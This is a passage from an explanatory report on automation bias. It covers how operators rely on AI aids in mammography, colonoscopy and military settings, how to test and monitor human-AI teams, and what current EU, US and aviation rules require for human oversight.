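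The last two rows seem to be shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the person already agreed with it. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easier trials each would have had about 524 such trials, close to the 516 the researchers counted. If so, somebody who gave the right answer and kept it would count as having rejected right advice, and the 44% is weak evidence of algorithm aversion. When the AI advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, according to the researchers' adjusted estimates.

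The paper is also inconsistent about how often people changed their answers overall. Its text gives 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for civilians, while its tables give 14% and 23%.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the difference but say they can't prove it. The cadets were already much better at the task. The civilians did barely better than chance in the practice rounds, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but a score from five rounds is a crude measure of skill.

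The surveys were also three years apart, and AI tools became much more familiar in that time. West Point selects its students, the civilians came from nine countries, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. In the adjusted analysis, people's knowledge and experience of AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice, which counts against the idea that AI education made the difference. The full sample of 9,000 adults also responded to stated testing, as the cadets did.

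To find out whether training works, the academy could randomly assign some cadets to take it before the test and others after. The test would also need to include targets that the aid fails to flag, because this experiment could not measure omission errors.

### Matching remedies to failures

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Operator reads the case before seeing the AI's output | Early commitment to the AI's answer; too little search of unmarked areas | Moderate for resisting wrong advice, mixed for overall accuracy |
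| Forced first answer, delay or click | Accepting wrong advice without thinking | Moderate but mixed, with no overall gain in the main experiment |
| Explanation that is quick to check | Accepting wrong advice because checking is hard | Moderate, from five experiments with mazes |
| Heat map | Not knowing what the AI's answer is based on | Weak, with no clear benefit in mammography and signs of harm in radiography |
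| Confidence display | Checking the wrong cases | Mixed, and dependent on honest numbers that vary between cases |
| Reasoning support without a verdict | Thinking only about the option the AI recommends | Early, with little evidence yet on the quality of decisions |
| Specific warning about errors | Checking too little | Limited, from one small experiment, mostly with students |
| Accountability | Making too little effort | Conflicting |
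| Planted errors in training | Complacency after a long run of successes | Promising for checking, less clear for accuracy |
| Statement of how well tested the aid is | Trusting tested and untested aids equally | Limited, since people respond to it but may not decide better |

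## Testing the person and the system together

Researchers have tested most of these remedies only in short experiments, many of them with students or online volunteers. An organisation that buys an aid can't tell from these results, or from the algorithm's accuracy, how its own staff will use it. Breast screening illustrates the problem, because radiologists have used two generations of software and researchers have measured the results in clinics.

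### The first generation of mammography software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998. The radiologist read the images, the software marked suspicious spots, and the radiologist looked again. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying extra for this in 2002, and most US screening clinics adopted it.

In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a study of 43 US facilities, seven of which had introduced the software. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this could be due to chance. According to Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, detection of in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, also rose by 34% without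 a matching rise in invasive ones, though that increase could be due to chance too.

In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues compared about 496,000 digital mammograms read with the software and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and radiologists who had read mammograms both ways missed more cancers when they used the software.

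Neither study assigned the software at random, so clinics that used it may have differed from those that didn't. Still, a large benefit would probably have shown up in at least one of them. The cry-wolf effect may be one reason for the failure. If 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, and the software marks 90% of their mammograms and half of everyone else's, fewer than 1% of the marked mammograms show cancer.

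### What the Swedish trial tested

The Swedish screening trial described earlier, called MASAI, used a newer and more accurate AI system. It also changed how many radiologists read each mammogram, based on a risk score from 1 to 10 that the AI gave every examination. The table gives the figures for the AI group in Lång and colleagues' interim report on the first 80,000 women.

| AI risk score | Share of examinations | Radiologists reading | Marks on suspicious spots | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
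|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 76% | One | No | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 16% | One | Yes | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 7% | Two | Yes | 208 | 72.3 |

Radiologists knew the score from the start, but they read the images before looking at any marks. The software also flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of examinations, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They did not follow the flag automatically, recalling 189 of the 490 flagged women. Of those 189, 136 had cancer. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each examination without AI.

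Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the higher sensitivity did not come with more false alarms.

Sensitivity here means the percentage of cancers found at screening, out of all cancers diagnosed either at screening or between rounds. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and another 1.55 per 1,000 were diagnosed between rounds, so sensitivity was about 80.5% (6.4/(6.4 + 1.55)). If the rate between rounds had stayed at the comparison group's 1.76, sensitivity would still have reached 78%. Most of the improvement therefore reflects more cancers found at screening rather than fewer cancers between rounds.

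Some of those additional cancers might never have harmed anyone. In the interim results, radiologists found 60 in situ cancers with AI and 38 without it, and in situ cancers are the most likely to be harmless. But in the final results, the AI group had fewer invasive cancers between screening rounds (75 against 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48). Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

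The trial mainly tested whether using AI led to many more cancers being found between screening rounds. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the data ruled out an increase above 18%. They could not show that AI reduced the number.

In the interim report, the AI group also had 36,886 fewer readings, a 44.3% lower workload. Nearly all of the reduction came from the rule that examinations scored 1 to 9 needed only one reader, which removed 36,815 second readings. Nobody measured how long the radiologists spent reading, but Lång and colleagues estimate that the reduction would have saved one radiologist 4.6 months at 50 examinations an hour.

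### Which part of the workflow helped

The trial gives good evidence that the whole arrangement worked, but much less evidence about why. It covered only one AI system, one make of mammography machine and 16 mostly experienced radiologists at one reading centre.

The marks may have drawn radiologists' eyes to cancers they would otherwise have missed. Delaying the marks until after a first look may have kept them from disrupting the search of the rest of the breast. Concentrating second readings on the 7% of examinations with most of the cancers may have directed them to where they helped most. The instruction about the riskiest 1% could have raised detection by itself.

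The score could also have changed the radiologists' criterion. A radiologist who knows that one in 14 women in a group has cancer should accept weaker evidence than one who knows the rate is one in 5,000. Lång and colleagues designed the workflow with this in mind, writing that they wanted to take advantage of the bias that AI introduces. They expected fewer false alarms among low scores and fewer misses among high ones. If they are right, the trial benefited from the same tendency that misled radiologists in the automation-bias experiments.

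All these changes were introduced together, so comparing the two groups can't separate their effects. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that Kristina Lång's team is now running the same AI on the comparison group's mammograms. This will show whether errors fell where the team expected, but it won't separate the effect of seeing a low score from the effect of having one reader, because the two occurred together in examinations with low scores.

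A trial with four groups could do better, with one group having the marks, one the sorting by risk, one both and one neither. Each woman's result would help estimate the separate effects of the marks and the sorting, so the trial need not be twice as large unless researchers also want to know how the two interact.

The National Cancer Institute lists another trial, a two-year US study, that comes closer to isolating the effect of the reading aid because it randomly assigns three-dimensional mammograms to interpretation with or without AI.

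### The German safety net

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a German study that tested a different way of showing AI output. The study followed about 462,000 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read each examination, and each radiologist could choose between an ordinary image viewer and one with AI.

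The AI labelled more than half of the examinations "normal" in the radiologist's list. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it gave no alert while the radiologist read the images. If the radiologist then called the examination normal, a "safety net" prompt showed the suspicious area with a request for a second look.

| What happened in the AI group | Examinations |
|---|---|
| At least one radiologist used the AI viewer | 260,739 |
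| AI rated the images highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist called them normal and saw the prompt | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed the assessment | 1,077 |
| Clinic recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

About one prompt in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, a high yield for an alert about something so rare. The prompts appeared in fewer than 1% of examinations. Radiologists rejected about half of the prompts, and it will take two to three years of follow-up to learn how many of those were right.

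After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. The safety net's 204 cancers come to about 0.8 per 1,000, which could account for most of the difference. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, but the other radiologist might have flagged some of them.

Before the adjustment, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0 cancers per 1,000, and radiologists recalled more women with AI, not fewer (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4). Some radiologists had read the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer and switched to their usual software for the rest, so more of the cancers were counted in the comparison group. The researchers corrected for this by giving most weight to examinations that could equally well have ended up in either group. The result held up under several other methods,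 but it depends on a correction that a randomised trial like MASAI does not need.

PRAIM's published counts may also reflect omission errors. Among examinations the AI rated normal, radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers in 154,891 (1.3 per 10,000), while those in the comparison group found 25 in 107,164 (2.3 per 10,000). Radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on an examination labelled normal and 30 seconds on one with no label, so they may have looked less carefully. The difference in detection rates could also be due to chance or to the radiologists' choice of viewer. If the label did cause it, radiologists missed about 16 cancers as a result, far fewer than the safety net found.

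### Performance when the AI is off

A trial of people using an aid doesn't show how well they work without it afterwards. In a 2025 study that Sánchez reviews, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined this in colonoscopy. Doctors at four Polish centres had started using AI that highlights possible polyps on the video. The researchers looked only at procedures done without AI and counted how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

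In the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). In the three months after, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences they measured.

Dependence on the highlighting is the obvious explanation, but differences in the patients or the season could also explain the result, because the study compared two periods instead of two randomly chosen groups. Three months is also a short time for experienced endoscopists to lose a skill. They may have kept it but searched less carefully, which would call for a different remedy. The confidence interval may also be too narrow, because it matches a calculation that treats all 1,443 procedures as independent, although only 19 doctors performed them.

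Clinics may still have good reason to keep the AI even if the loss is real. Two randomised trials in Sánchez's review found that similar software raised the share of procedures in which doctors found an adenoma by about 9 and 14 percentage points. Suppose a clinic's share rises by 9 points when the AI is on and falls by 6 when it is off, both compared with its earlier performance. The clinic then finds adenomas in more procedures overall as long as it uses the AI in more than 40% of them. The loss matters most for patients whose doctor has no AI, for example because the doctor has moved to a hospital without it or the software has failed.

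### Comparing the person, the AI and the pair

A useful test measures operators working as they do now, the AI alone, and operators with the AI, all on comparable cases. Leaving one out can be very misleading. Sánchez describes a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a 2023 chatbot model. The doctors' median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Without that last result, the model would have looked nearly useless. The problem was how the doctors used it or how it presented its answers, and a better model might not have solved either.

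*Artificial Intelligence in Large-scale Breast Cancer Screening (ScreenTrustCAD)*, a Swedish study, used a paired design in which two radiologists and an AI each recorded a decision on the same examinations. Researchers can then work out what each combination would have found. According to Eisemann and colleagues, one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women.

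When the same people work with and without the aid, testers should vary which condition comes first, which the researchers in several of the reader studies described earlier did not do. The test should also show the output the way the finished product will. A joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), points out that it can matter whether the AI reads first, alongside the radiologist or second.

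### Planting errors and recording the first one

To find out whether people catch an aid's mistakes, testers have to include some. They should use mistakes the system really makes, and include both false marks and missed targets because people may handle the two very differently.

The error rate is harder to get right. If an aid is wrong on one case in 200, testers need 10,000 cases to see 50 errors. Most experiments save time by making errors common, which can make people more watchful. A reasonable compromise is to run one test with many errors to learn which kinds people miss, and another with few to measure how often people miss them when the aid seems dependable.

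Testers can divide the second test among many people. If 100 analysts each review 100 images, they will encounter about 50 mistakes between them, although about 60 analysts will see none. Testers can also mix prepared cases into ordinary work, as the researchers did when they added cancer cases to a clinic's mammograms, as long as someone removes those cases before they affect a real decision.

Testers should report how each person responds to the aid's first mistake separately from how they respond to later ones. Before the first mistake, the person has only seen the aid succeed, as have most operators when a reliable system fails. Catching an error can make people start checking the aid again for a while, so an average over ten errors can make a team look safer than it is. Each person has only one first failure, so testers need about 100 operators to estimate, within ten percentage points,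 the share who catch it.

### Measuring checking and reliance

Accuracy alone can't show whether people examined the evidence or were lucky that the aid was right. Testers can record which data people open, how long they spend on it and, with eye-tracking, where they look. They also need a standard for how much checking is enough, as Moray and Inagaki asked for. People can open every reading they need and still miss a mistake, as in the space-capsule experiment, so it helps to stop some trials and ask them what they saw.

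For reliance, two measures proposed by Max Schemmer and colleagues in 2023 have become common. People answer first, see the advice and then give a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* describes the measures, which we can write as:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

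They leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, which reveal little about judgement. The ideal analyst from the earlier worked example would score low on the second, so 100% on both is the wrong target. The table compares this analyst with one who shifts only half as far.

| | Ideal shift | Half the ideal shift |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 97% | 77% |
| Relative self-reliance | 21% | 59% |
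| Correct overall | 93.5% | 91.2% |

The second analyst looks more balanced and independent but makes more mistakes. Testers should therefore compare both measures to those of an ideal user of the same aid, and account for how much harm each kind of error does.

Asking for a first answer is also one of the forcing designs that make people less likely to accept wrong advice. If the real product shows its advice immediately, a test that asks for first answers will probably make people look more careful than they will be when they use it. Testers can avoid this by showing some people the advice immediately and estimating unaided accuracy from others who never see it.

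The evidence behind these measures is also narrow. Of the 22 studies in the review, 20 used people without relevant expertise, and seven used a simulated AI. Most looked at single sessions, so they provide little evidence about how reliance changes over months.

### Real workload and real software

Operators should take the test with their normal queue, interruptions and other duties. An operator who can check every case at 24 an hour may have to skip some at 60, and a test in a quiet laboratory would not show this. Testers could run the aid at the expected workload and again at the heaviest load the organisation plans for, and record when operators start skipping checks.

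In PRAIM, the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images at once, and its annotations did not display properly in other software. Both problems gave radiologists reasons to use their old viewer for difficult cases, where the safety net could help. Testing the algorithm on stored images would not have revealed these problems.

### Monitoring after release

A successful test can go out of date when the software changes. The PRAIM software received ten updates during the study, three of which changed the AI models. Lång's team is keeping the MASAI mammograms to run updated algorithms on them. This is an easy way to catch a worse algorithm, but it can't show how radiologists would respond to the algorithm's new pattern of errors.

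The cases can change as well. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography AI in British screening. The AI did well on 115,973 past mammograms, but when it ran live at 12 sites, the new images differed enough that the researchers had to reset its threshold. They found this out safely because the AI's output did not affect anyone's care.

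Users often can't spot such problems themselves, because they see one case at a time. Hundreds of US hospitals used the original version of Epic's sepsis software before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers did so in 2021, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false.

Sánchez proposes tracking how often staff override the aid. This rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret, since a rate near zero could mean that staff accept recommendations blindly, that the aid is excellent, or that the cases happened to be easy. The rate would be more useful if staff also briefly recorded why they overrode the aid and, for a sample of the recommendations they accepted, why they accepted them.

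Sánchez also suggests regularly checking how well staff work without AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one, a clinic would need about 800 unaided procedures before and another 800 after, far more than one doctor does in a few months. Switching off the AI for that many patients could also lead doctors to miss adenomas. Recorded videos with known answers would be safer, although doctors who know they are being tested may search harder than usual.

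Someone also has to act on what monitoring finds and test whether the fix works. Kahn and colleagues describe how the US road-safety regulator examined nearly 1,000 crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes while the driver supervises. The regulator concluded that the design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and added more prominent alerts through a software update. Four months later, the regulator opened a new investigation that covered the update.

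### What current rules ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, remain aware of automation bias, and stop the system.

A July 2026 amendment postponed these duties. According to Sánchez, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, which includes most medical devices. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027.

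Article 14 sets no minimum for how many of the system's errors an overseer must catch, so a maker could try to comply with warnings and training. Sánchez describes a reason to doubt that this is enough. In a 2026 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors a chatbot's suggestions on six cases. For one group, they planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, but those who received the errors still reasoned less accurately than the rest. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat.

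In the United States, the FDA's January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support explains which software is not regulated as a medical device. One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, so mammography AI remains a regulated device. The guidance also relaxes the FDA's approach to some software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The review condition doesn't require anyone to measure whether busy doctors review the basis for recommendations, or whether they catch more errors when they do.

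The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) regulates aviation separately. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the agency distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that works with one as a team, and asks for more evidence as the AI takes on more of the work. The paper also covers human factors, such as whether explanations suit the user and the time available. It gives applicants a good list of things to design for, but sets no common limit on how often a crew may accept a wrong recommendation or fail to notice that one is missing. In late 2025, the agency began consulting on formal specifications.

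The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, trained operators and understandable controls. The directive doesn't define "appropriate" with a number, which makes sense for weapons as different as a missile interceptor and an armed drone. But it also doesn't specify how much time operators need, what they must check or how many wrong targets they should be able to catch. Because it applies to weapons, it may not cover planning software such as Maven, where people can accept a mistaken target long before anyone fires.
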